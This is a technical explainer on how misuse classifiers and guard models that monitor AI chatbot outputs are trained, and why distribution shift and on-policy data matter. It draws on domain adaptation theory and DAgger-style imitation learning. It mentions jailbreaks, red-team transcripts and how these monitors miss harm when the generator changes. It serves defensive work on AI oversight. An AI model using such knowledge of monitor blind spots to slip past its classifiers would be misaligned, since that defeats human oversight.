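# Distribution shift and on-policy data in training misuse classifiers for AI outputs

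## What a misuse classifier is and where its training text comes from

A misuse classifier is a model that reads what people ask an AI system, or what the system writes back, and scores the text for harmful use. If the score is high enough, the operator can block the reply, route the conversation to a stricter model or send it to a human reviewer. The generator is the model whose outputs the classifier reads, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Generators learn during training to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. A separate classifier can still catch the harmful replies that result.

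A classifier learns from labelled examples, which might be social media posts, conversations generated by another model, or logs from last year's product. The text a classifier learned from is its source distribution, and the text it meets in use is its target distribution. Any difference between them is distribution shift, and a classifier that makes few mistakes on its source text may make many more on its target text. The obvious remedy is to train on on-policy data, which is text from the system the classifier will guard, under the conditions of its use. How much this helps has to be measured, and that is slightly difficult because a working classifier changes the text it reads.

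### What the classifier reads and how engineers build it

Input classifiers read the user's prompt before the generator answers, output classifiers read the reply, and exchange classifiers read both together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an exchange classifier at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It scores the prompt, then rescores the conversation after each batch of tokens (word fragments) in the reply. It reads both sides because a reply in agreed code words looks innocent without the prompt that set up the code.

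This choice also determines how much a change of generator affects the classifier. People write the prompts, so an input classifier may carry over to a new generator with little trouble. The input to output and exchange classifiers includes the generator's text, so it changes as soon as a new generator is deployed.

Most open classifiers are guard models, language models that engineers have fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, lay out the usual design: the guard receives a prompt, or a prompt with its response, and produces a one-word verdict. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible words:

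score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that applies a policy given in its instructions, without being fine-tuned for the task. Neither design is consistently better. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), general models used as judges raised false alarms on 33% of harmless items and missed 18% of harmful ones, averaged over models and benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 raised false alarms on 5% but missed 35%, while another guard, WildGuard, raised false alarms on 13% and missed 11%.

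After fine-tuning, a classifier may keep applying what it learned from its training text even when its instructions ask for something else. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a model to spot harmful requests, then asked it whether the user in similar conversations was French. The model still answered yes for harmful conversations, although it had answered correctly before the fine-tuning.

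A probe is a much smaller classifier, often just a weighted sum, that takes the generator's internal activations as input instead of its text. The generator has already computed those activations, so a probe needs very little extra compute, though *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) warns that probes are fragile to distribution shift. Engineers also chain classifiers. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10% to a second, more accurate one. The second classifier's target distribution is therefore the traffic that the first one flags, which is very different from ordinary traffic.

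### Where the training text comes from

Human writing on social media is the oldest source of training text and the least like a generator's output. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *ToxicChat* that people on social media state their views, whereas people using a chatbot ask questions and give instructions, so a friendly-sounding request can be harmful. They labelled about 10,000 prompts that users had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and trained the same small language model on different datasets. The model caught 37% of the toxic prompts when trained on a mix of six older toxicity datasets and 69% when trained on chat prompts. The share of its flags that were correct also rose, from 50% to 76%.

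Benchmark prompts are closer in form because they address a chatbot. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets. About half are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them, and another 26 come from templates with slots to fill. Very few contain natural conversations with a model. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 draw wholly or partly on older ones. A benchmark prompt is often a researcher's idea of what a bad actor would type. If it comes without a reply, anyone building an output classifier has to choose a model to answer it.

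Synthetic conversations solve the supply problem because a language model can write as many as needed. Martin and Roger used 50,000 about chemical harm and 50,000 about cyber harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a vendor's technical report, describes a corpus of about 1.26 million records built from a written policy with 2,940 subcategories. The report says that freely generated prompts tend to be "lexically clean and stylistically uniform", which inflates test scores and leaves a gap between the prompts and real traffic. It describes this as a known weakness of the method but does not quantify the gap. To address it, the report proposes imitating the register of real text and pairing every harmful topic with a harmless prompt that uses much the same vocabulary.

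Replies from other models are at least machine-written, but they don't come from the model the classifier will monitor. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline for Roblox Guard 1.0, a moderation model, in which a prompted model invents an adversarial scenario and a target model answers it. It matters which model answers. When Liu and colleagues ran the original Llama Guard on replies from ten generators, its F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, with 100 as perfect) ranged from 44 on Llama 2's replies to 75 on Koala's. Writing style may not explain the whole gap, because F1 also depends on the share of harmful replies, and generators differ in how often they comply with harmful requests.

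Generators that refuse harmful requests produce few harmful replies for a classifier to learn from. To get more of them for their test set, *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added copies of two open models that had been edited to stop refusing. Those copies may not write like a deployed model that has been jailbroken. Wu and colleagues also scored 18 guards on reasoning traces, the working-out that newer generators write before their final answer. The average F1 was 76 on prompts, 71 on final answers and 66 on the traces, which most guards never trained on.

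Red-team transcripts record people trying to break a system. They can come from the model the classifier will monitor, and they contain the devious cases that other sources lack. But the testers are working on assigned tasks. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, gave theirs eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and rewarded strategies that worked across all of them. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot like that, so such transcripts are poor material for teaching a classifier what harmless traffic looks like.

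Production traffic is the target distribution itself, at least until the generator or the users change. But harm is rare in it and labels cost money, so builders skew it before they train on it. For *Bielik Guard* (2026), Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues collected Polish chatbot prompts and social media posts, and filtered them towards dangerous topics until 45% of the set was harmful or potentially so. In practice builders blend sources. OpenAI's moderation classifier was trained on more than 150,000 labelled samples, including production data and synthetic text, according to *RSafe* (2025). Llama Guard 4 was trained on the human preference data of earlier versions plus new multilingual text and images, according to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026). A company that attaches a downloaded open guard to its own newly trained generator can be fairly sure that none of the guard's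 training text came from that generator.

### Three ways the text can shift

Statisticians sort distribution shift by which part of the relation between a text *x* and its correct label *y* changes. The examples here come from the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of texts, p(*x*), changes, but the correct label for each text, given by p(*y* | *x*), does not. For example, a program that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs may have to do it with cartoons, where a drawn cat should still be labeled a cat. For a misuse classifier, a simple case is a new generator that phrases the same harmful and harmless answers differently.

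Under label shift, the share of each label, p(*y*), changes, but the distribution of examples within each label, p(*x* | *y*), stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. Chat services seem to differ in their share of harmful text. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, has toxic content in 2.9% of user messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool produced both figures, so some of the difference may come from the tool's errors.

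Under concept shift, p(*y* | *x*) changes, meaning that the same text has a different correct label. For example, the right name for a soft drink varies across the United States. Harm categories can shift in this way too, some much more than others. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 392 test conversations under several companies' written definitions. For hate speech, labels from different sources differed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, labels from any two definitions differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000. A company that rewrites its definition of non-violent crime can therefore make a large part of its old labels wrong.

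Real changes rarely fit just one of these categories. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between covariate and label shift subtle. A new generator usually causes both, because it writes differently and refuses more or less often, which changes the share of harmful replies.

### Two meanings of on-policy

People use "on-policy" loosely, without separating its weaker and stronger senses. In the weak sense, text is on-policy if it comes from the same generator that the classifier will guard. Martin and Roger did something similar with a general instruction dataset. They replaced its answers, which various GPT models had written, with new ones from the model they were training, so that training would not also teach it another model's style.

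Text is on-policy in the strict sense if that generator wrote it while the classifier was acting on the conversation. Suppose a user asks how to open a jammed lock at home. Without a classifier, the generator explains and the user moves on to the next question. With one, a false alarm blocks the explanation, the user rephrases and adds that the house is theirs, and the generator answers a different prompt. From the second turn onwards, the two transcripts have little in common, even though the user and generator are the same. An exchange classifier can also stop a reply partway through, so the rest is never generated.

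Every strictly on-policy transcript is therefore also weakly on-policy, but not vice versa. The two senses cover the same text only when conversations last one turn, the classifier scores complete replies, and nobody changes their behaviour after a block. The strict sense is also tied to a particular classifier at a particular setting, so replacing the classifier makes earlier logs slightly off-policy. Shadow deployment, in which a new classifier scores live traffic without acting on it, produces text that is only weakly on-policy for that classifier. Cunningham and colleagues used shadow deployment to measure their final system's flag rate, which was 0.05% of production traffic.

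### Error rates, and why rare harm makes them treacherous

A classifier outputs a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the text counts as flagged. Four measures describe what happens next.

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful.
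- AUROC is the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. When Wróbel and colleagues recalibrated how their smaller model handled crime, its false positive rate on real prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, and its recall on a set of mostly crime-related toxic prompts fell from 70% to 56%. AUROC is useful for comparisons because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages over thresholds that no operator would accept. Martin and Roger therefore add a version that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lower rates.

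These error rates depend on the evaluation as well as the classifier. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, flagged 4% of harmless items and missed 50% of harmful ones in *Safety-Flag*. Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with false positive rates far above the miss rates. Differences in prompting or threshold may explain part of the reversal, but someone who had read only one of the evaluations would have wrongly predicted the results of the other.

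Precision is the most misleading of the four measures because it depends on how common harm is. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the company then ships a new generator whose harmless answers get slightly higher scores from the classifier, the false positive rate could rise to 0.5%.

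| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 2% |

Reviewers who used to find one real case in every eleven or twelve flags now find one in just over fifty. The operator can raise the threshold to restore the old false positive rate, but recall will fall.

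A typical benchmark would barely show the change. On 500 harmful and 500 harmless texts, the same two classifiers would have precisions of 99.9% and 99.5%, and the expected number of false alarms would rise from 0.5 to 2.5. Detecting the problem takes many thousands of harmless texts from the new generator.

Classifiers can perform very differently on real traffic. Wróbel and colleagues ran seven of them on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users. False positive rates ranged from 0.6% to 17.2%, and precision ranged from 8% for the smallest Llama Guard 3 to 78% for their own model. Annotators judged each model by its own definition of harm, so the figures reflect both the quality of the classifiers and how broadly their policies define harm. The study doesn't measure recall because annotators labelled only the prompts that at least one classifier had flagged, so the number of harmful prompts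 that all seven missed is unknown.

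## What statistical theory says when the text source changes

Statisticians call this problem domain adaptation, and they were studying it years before ChatGPT appeared. A typical case is a spam filter that was trained on existing users' email and now has to work for a new user. The developer has plenty of labelled text from the source distribution (the existing users' email) and plenty of text from the target distribution (the new user's email), but little or none of the target text is labelled. A company that applies an old misuse classifier to a new generator has the same problem, because it can collect millions of the new generator's replies but has few or no labels for them.

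### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result. For every classifier *h* in a class *H* of possible classifiers, and leaving out a small correction for finite samples,

target error(*h*) ≤ source error(*h*) + ½ *d*(source, target) + λ

Error is the share of texts that the classifier labels wrongly. The source error is what an ordinary held-out test measures.

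The divergence *d* measures how different source and target text are, based on disagreements between classifiers in *H*. Two classifiers may disagree more often on one kind of text than on the other, and ½*d* is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs in *H*. Calculating *d* requires no harm labels. In practice, engineers approximate it by training a model to tell source text from target text. If that model has accuracy *a* on equal amounts of each, ½*d* is at least about 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

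The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, on source text plus target text, that any single classifier can achieve. It is small if one rule for spotting harm works on both, and large under concept shift. For example, any two of the definitions of non-violent crime that Berlin and Swanda compared disagree on at least 209 of every 1,000 conversations. Any answer to one of those conversations is wrong under one of the two definitions, so λ would be at least 0.209.

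To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves λ. On source text, *h* and *h*\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors. Moving to target text changes the disagreement by at most ½*d*. Adding the target error of *h*\* gives the bound.

Nobody can estimate λ without target labels, because part of it is an error on target text. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to measure λ would have no need to adapt a source classifier. They ignored λ in their own experiments on Amazon reviews, where words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a training objective that removes the separate source-error term from the bound, but the bound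 still includes λ, which is unavoidable in the worst case.

The bound also counts all mistakes equally, which is a problem for misuse classifiers. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything has an error of 0.01%, so even a guarantee of at most 1% error is compatible with zero recall. The bound can be applied to harmful texts alone, but identifying those texts in the target data again requires labels.

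### Why the bound is nearly empty for two chatbots

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell which of two chatbots had written a reply. Across ten pairs of commercial systems, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%. If a guard model can draw the same distinctions, ½*d* is at least 0.94. The upper bound on target error is then at least 94% plus the other two terms, so at best it rules out error rates above 94%.

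A classifier can still work well when the bound guarantees nothing. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the bound's condition "overly strong" and give a toy example in which the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog and yellow in every test photograph. The divergence is as large as it can be, yet nobody expects a sensible classifier to fail.

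Their alternative theorem applies when the learned classifier and the true rule each depend on only a few features. If those features have the same joint distribution in source and target, low error carries over however much everything else changes. For example, if neither the classifier nor the true rule depends on bullet points, a new generator can use more of them without raising the error.

The condition covers the features the classifier actually uses, as well as the ones it should use. A classifier could learn to label cats and dogs correctly when the pixel is red and swap the labels when it is yellow. This rule fits every training photograph, where the pixel is red, and is wrong on every test photograph, where it is yellow. Aaronson and colleagues rely on a preference for rules with few features to exclude such cases. A fine-tuned language model doesn't come with a list of the features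 it uses, so an engineer can't check the condition directly.

In another line of work, testable learning with distribution shift, the algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then either outputs a classifier with an error guarantee or rejects. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this to neural networks. The guarantee is still relative to λ. The algorithm is only required to accept when the source and target distributions are identical, so it may correctly reject after every change of generator, leaving the developer without a classifier.

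### Reweighting old text to resemble new text

Under covariate shift the old labels remain correct, and the source merely contains the wrong mix of texts. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) describes the classic correction, importance weighting. Each source text gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = p_target(*x*) / p_source(*x*)

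so a text that the new generator would write twice as often counts double. The weighted average loss on source text then equals, in expectation, the plain average loss on target text. Shimodaira showed that with large samples these weights are optimal when the model family can't express the true relation. When it can, equal weights are optimal, so a very flexible classifier may have less to gain.

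In most fields the weights are hard to find. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* warns that estimating two densities and dividing one by the other tends to work poorly. Language models are unusual because they assign a probability to every text, so anyone with access to both generators' probabilities can compute the ratio. But even exact weights don't help much when a handful of texts carry nearly all the weight.

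*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that a sample of roughly exp(KL) texts is both necessary and sufficient, provided that log *w*(*x*) usually stays close to its average over target texts. That average is KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the source, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The weights should average about 1, but with a much smaller sample they usually don't.

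*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives that KL divergence adds up over tokens, so long text is a problem. If a new generator differs from the old one by 0.05 nats per token, it gives each token it writes a probability about 5% higher, on average, than the old one would have.

| Length of reply | KL divergence | Source texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5 nats | about 150 |
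| 200 tokens | 10 nats | about 22,000 |
| 400 tokens | 20 nats | about 500 million |
| 800 tokens | 40 nats | about 2 × 10¹⁷ |

Real gaps seem to be much larger than 0.05 nats per token, which is about 0.02 bits per byte at four bytes per token. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) compared models on 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. The median divergence was 0.12 bits per byte between copies of one small model that differed only in their random seed, 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version, and 2.2 between random pairs of models. Even for the gap between random seeds, weighting whole texts of 400 tokens would require about 10⁵⁸ of them. The figures would differ for chatbot replies, but they would have to be far smaller for weighting whole replies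 to be practical.

Rare harm increases the required sample size further. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the sample needed to estimate a rare event's probability within a small relative error depends on the divergence of the target *restricted to the event*. If 1 target text in 10,000 is harmful, and harmful texts have the same average log weight as the rest, the required sample grows by a factor of 10,000, from 500 million to 5 trillion. A source with extra harmful text reduces this number. The older variance-based calculation never gives a smaller threshold and sometimes gives an infinite one (*Beyond exponential tilting*, 2026).

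Engineers can instead weight by coarse properties such as language, topic or length. This makes the divergences much smaller and the sample sizes reasonable, but it assumes that the remaining differences don't affect the classifier's errors. Stavropoulos warns that choosing weights to make source text resemble target text can increase λ by any amount, and that nobody would notice because λ is unobservable.

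Reweighting the source data can't correct for kinds of text that the source never produces. Suppose that 10% of the new generator's output is of a kind that the old one never produced, such as working exploit code. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard argument, which considers two labelling rules that agree on all source text but give opposite labels to the new kind. The source data are the same under both rules, so the algorithm produces the same classifier. Its error rates on the new kind of text under the two rules add up to 100%, so under at least one rule it mislabels at least half of that text, or at least 5% of the new generator's output. A language model usually gives even very strange text some tiny probability, but a text with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ won't turn up in a training set.

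### When only the share of harm changes

Label shift is much easier to correct. Because harmful and harmless texts each look as they did before, the classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use this to recover the new share of harm without any target labels. With two classes their method reduces to

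share of harm = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

An operator can estimate the share of harmful texts in the target data from the classifier's flag rate on that data and its recall and false positive rate on labelled source text. For example, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 1.89% of texts when 1% are harmful. If the flag rate then rises to 2.78%, the estimated share of harmful texts is 2%. The operator can give harmful training examples more weight to match the new share, or lower the classifier's threshold.

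The method works even with an inaccurate classifier, as long as recall differs from the false positive rate and the source contains both classes. Its most important assumption is that the texts within each class haven't changed. This is plausible when the generator stays the same and a news event brings in more people with bad intentions, but it is hard to defend after the generator changes. In the example, a new generator whose harmless replies raise the false positive rate from 1% to 1.9% would produce the same flag rate of 2.78% with no increase in harm.

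These two explanations call for opposite responses, since extra false alarms are a reason to raise the threshold and extra harm is a reason to lower it. More generally, Jhawar and Wang (2026) prove in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* that if two equally likely situations produce the same unlabelled evidence but have different best responses, any method that uses only that evidence chooses wrongly at least half the time on average. Richer evidence, such as the whole distribution of scores, can sometimes distinguish the two situations, but more sophisticated processing of the flag rate can't.

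The formula is also sensitive to small measurement errors when harm is rare. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, a classifier with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.10% flags about 0.109% of outputs. An engineer who had measured the false positive rate as 0.11% would calculate a negative share of harm.

### When the source gives away the label

The red pixel problem can also arise in misuse classifiers. A builder with too few harmful replies may take most of them from a more compliant model, A, and most of the harmless replies from the product's own generator, B. Suppose that 90% of the harmful training texts come from A, but only 10% of the harmless ones, and the rest come from B. A balanced set of 10,000 texts then has 4,500 harmful and 500 harmless texts from A, and 500 harmful and 4,500 harmless texts from B.

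| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 |
| Harmless | 500 | 4,500 |

The rule "flag anything that sounds like A" correctly classifies 9,000 of these texts, an accuracy of 90%. In deployment all the text comes from B, so the rule flags nothing and recall falls from 90% to zero. The false positive rate also falls, from 10% to zero, which might look like an improvement on a dashboard.

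Classifiers can easily learn style. Sun and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a reply barely reduced their classifiers' accuracy at identifying which model wrote it, and that the first token alone was enough to pick the right model out of four or five about half the time. Recognising harm, however, usually requires understanding what the reply means.

A real classifier would probably learn some of both style and content. If the two are independent within each class, the ideal classifier for this training set multiplies the odds of harm by nine when a text comes from A and divides them by nine when it comes from B. A reply from B whose content alone would justify an 80% probability of harm gets 31%. The odds for every reply from B are divided by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, and an operator who knew about the problem could fix it by lowering the threshold. This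 would not fix a classifier that learned style instead of content, because it would not rank the replies usefully.

An ordinary held-out test won't reveal this, because a random tenth of the training set has the same confound and the style rule scores 90% there too. Counting errors separately for each cell of the table shows the failure, since the rule misses all 500 harmful texts from B. Leave-one-dataset-out tests, which hold back a whole source, can also expose it.

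### Matched sources and fresh target text

The direct remedy is to have every source supply harmful and harmless text in the same proportion. A's style then doesn't help predict harm, and the style rule scores 50%. In the example, engineers could achieve this balance by giving the two small cells nine times the weight, but training would then rely heavily on 500 harmful texts from B. Reweighting would not work if B had supplied no harmful texts.

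Rewriting every training text with a single model, which looks easier than matching, may not hide the original generator. Sun and colleagues could still identify it with over 90% accuracy after another model had rephrased the replies. Matching removes the training benefit of telling generator A from generator B, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will work on a later generator, C.

Fresh labelled text from the target addresses the problem more fully. Ben-David and colleagues calculated how to mix a small amount of it with a large amount of source text. The noise from a small target sample shrinks as labels accumulate, but the bias from source text remains however much of it there is. With enough target labels, the best weight for the source data is therefore zero. For a linear classifier with 1,600 word features and a divergence typical of their product reviews, this happens at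 about 3,130 target labels under their bound. Beyond that, using even an infinite supply of source reviews would make the bound worse.

That number doesn't carry over to misuse. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, a random sample of 3,130 would contain 0.3 harmful ones on average. Engineers therefore have to search for or provoke harmful target text, and the result is no longer a random sample of the target distribution. The calculation also assumes that this distribution is fixed, but a classifier that blocks replies changes the exchanges that follow. DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm, handles such changes by retraining on whatever the learner encounters.

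### What is still open for large pretrained classifiers

Most of these guarantees depend on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 1,601 for the linear review classifier, but as Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge, it is typically far too large for the formulas to give meaningful numbers when the classifier is a neural network with billions of weights. So in practice, a company can't use the classical theory to predict whether its guard model will still work on text from the next generator.

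Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, argue that existing domain adaptation theory is insufficient for pretrained models and offer a replacement. They study a large frozen network with a small trainable adapter inside it. They prove that if a simpler adapter is enough when the network has had more pretraining, then more pretraining also makes error fall faster as target labels are added. Their experiments with image classifiers, and with language models that learn to take images as input, support the premise that larger models need simpler adapters. If the same holds for guard models, a modest number of labels from a new generator could reduce error substantially. But the theorem concerns regression, not rare classes, and doesn't yet directly cover LoRA, a popular method of fine-tuning language models with small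 added matrices.

Pretraining also weakens the impossibility argument. A guard model is trained on far more text than its labelled examples, including a great deal about weapons and fraud, so it may correctly label a kind of harm that its fine-tuning data never contained. None of these theorems gives the probability that it will, so an engineer has to estimate it by labelling some of the new generator's text and counting the guard model's errors.

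## What imitation learning proves about learners that shape their own inputs

A classifier that blocks replies changes its own later inputs, which domain adaptation theory doesn't account for. Roboticists faced the same problem when they trained cars to steer by copying human drivers, because the steering determines what the camera records next.

Imitation learning is the study of learners that copy an expert's decisions. A state is what the learner observes at one step, an action is what it does at that step, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. One run through the task is a trajectory, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, *T*.

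### Why copied driving leaves the road

The simplest imitation learning method is behaviour cloning, which records an expert's states and actions and trains a model to predict the action from the state. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a model trained this way to steer a car in a video game. The car soon leaves the road, and the usual explanations don't account for the failure. A linear model is adequate for the task, the error on held-out recordings is close to the training error, and a very large training set doesn't help.

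The human drove down the middle of the road, so the recordings contain almost no pictures taken from the edge. A small steering error moves the car towards the edge, where the pictures are unfamiliar and another error is more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the share of states on the expert's trajectories where the learner picks a different action, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

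learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + *T*²ε

The *T*²ε bound has a short proof, which uses an argument from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Suppose the learner and the expert start in the same state and face the same random draws. They stay on the same trajectory until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement is ε per step on average, so the chance of at least one in *T* steps is at most *T*ε. After that the learner may do badly at every step, which adds at most *T* to its total loss. Multiplying *T*ε by *T* gives the bound.

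With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, the maximum possible, so a learner that is right 99% of the time on the expert's states could in principle fail at every step when acting on its own. Real cases are usually milder, but the quadratic growth does occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. The model trains on correct previous items but uses its own predictions at test time. For 100 items and a 1% error rate, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, while a naive calculation gives 1.

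### DAgger, step by step

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy. At every state it reaches, the expert states the correct action, but the learner's own action is the one that takes effect.
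3. The new states, with the expert's labels, join all the data from earlier rounds.
4. A new policy trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.
5. After the last round, the engineer keeps the policy that did best on validation runs.

In the driving example, the learner drifts to the edge of the road, the human expert records how to steer back, and the next policy is trained on that correction. The expert can also take control for some steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

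The guarantee comes from online learning, where an algorithm picks a policy in each round and then incurs a loss. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. In DAgger, the loss in each round is the current policy's error rate on the states that the policy itself visits. Retraining on all the data so far has no regret if the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point).

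Suppose some single policy has an error rate of ε on the combined data from all the rounds. With enough rounds, the average error rate of DAgger's policies, each measured on the states it visits itself, is close to ε or lower. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so its error rate on the states it visits in use is about ε or lower. Behaviour cloning doesn't give this guarantee, because its ε is measured on the expert's states.

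The last step converts that error rate into a cost. Start from a trajectory that the expert controls throughout and hand the steps to the learner one at a time, beginning with the first. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Each step handed over adds at most *u* times the chance of a disagreement there, so the sum is at most *uT*ε. With enough rounds,

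learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + *uT*ε + a constant

With *T* = 100, ε = 0.01 and *u* = 1, the middle term is 1, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning. But the term grows with *u*. If the expert incurs up to ten steps' worth of cost in recovering from a mistake, the term is 10. If the expert cannot recover from some mistakes, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

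DAgger's ε may also be the higher of the two, because its policy has to fit the expert's decisions both in the middle of the road and at the edge. The number of rounds needed grows roughly with *uT*, even with unlimited data in each round. The theorem also assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Bagnell notes that the formal results cover linear predictors and a few similar methods, although DAgger often works well with other methods. Among misuse classifiers, the theorem therefore applies better to a linear probe on fixed activations than to a guard model.

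### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on three tasks. The first was Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. In each round a human steered for one lap, which gave about 1,000 labelled images, and a linear model learned to steer from a shrunken image of the screen. A model trained only on expert driving fell three or four times per lap, by Bagnell's account, and more expert laps didn't improve it. The model trained with DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

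The second task was Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner received 5,000 examples per round for 20 rounds and played randomly generated stages about 4,250 units long. DAgger's best version travelled 3,030 units on average before dying, running out of time or finishing. Behaviour cloning stopped improving far below that distance, and Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching obstacles, so its recordings contained no examples of getting unstuck.

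The third task was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, with the previous predicted letter as a clue to the next. A model that read each letter separately got 82% right. Training with correct previous letters raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain from DAgger is small here, and the learner has little influence over its inputs, since only 26 of the 154 input features encode the previous prediction and the rest come from the image. A misuse classifier is closer to the handwriting reader than to the kart driver if its past flags don't affect most of its inputs.

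### When recorded demonstrations are enough

For over a decade, the standard reading of these results was that long tasks require interactive training. Foster and colleagues showed that this was too pessimistic. They studied behaviour cloning with log loss, the usual loss for training language models, which rewards the learner for giving high probability to the expert's whole sequence of actions. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

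extra cost ≤ 8*R* log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of expert trajectories, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and *R* is the largest possible total cost of a trajectory. If only the outcome counts, as when a maths answer is right or wrong, *R* is 1 and the bound does not depend on the horizon *T*. If every step can add a cost of 1, *R* = *T* and the bound grows linearly with *T*, as DAgger's does.

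The old bound is still correct, but it uses only the error rate per step, not how the errors are spread across trajectories. An ε of 0.01 over 100 steps means one error per trajectory on average. If every trajectory has exactly one error, they all leave the expert's path and the average extra loss can reach 100. If all the errors fall in 1% of trajectories, the other 99% have none and the average extra loss is at most 1. Foster and colleagues bound the share of trajectories with any error directly, so they don't have to assume the worst spread.

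They also proved that, without further assumptions, no interactive algorithm can do better than this in general, even when mistakes are easy to repair. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy did no worse as the task became longer, which fits the theory.

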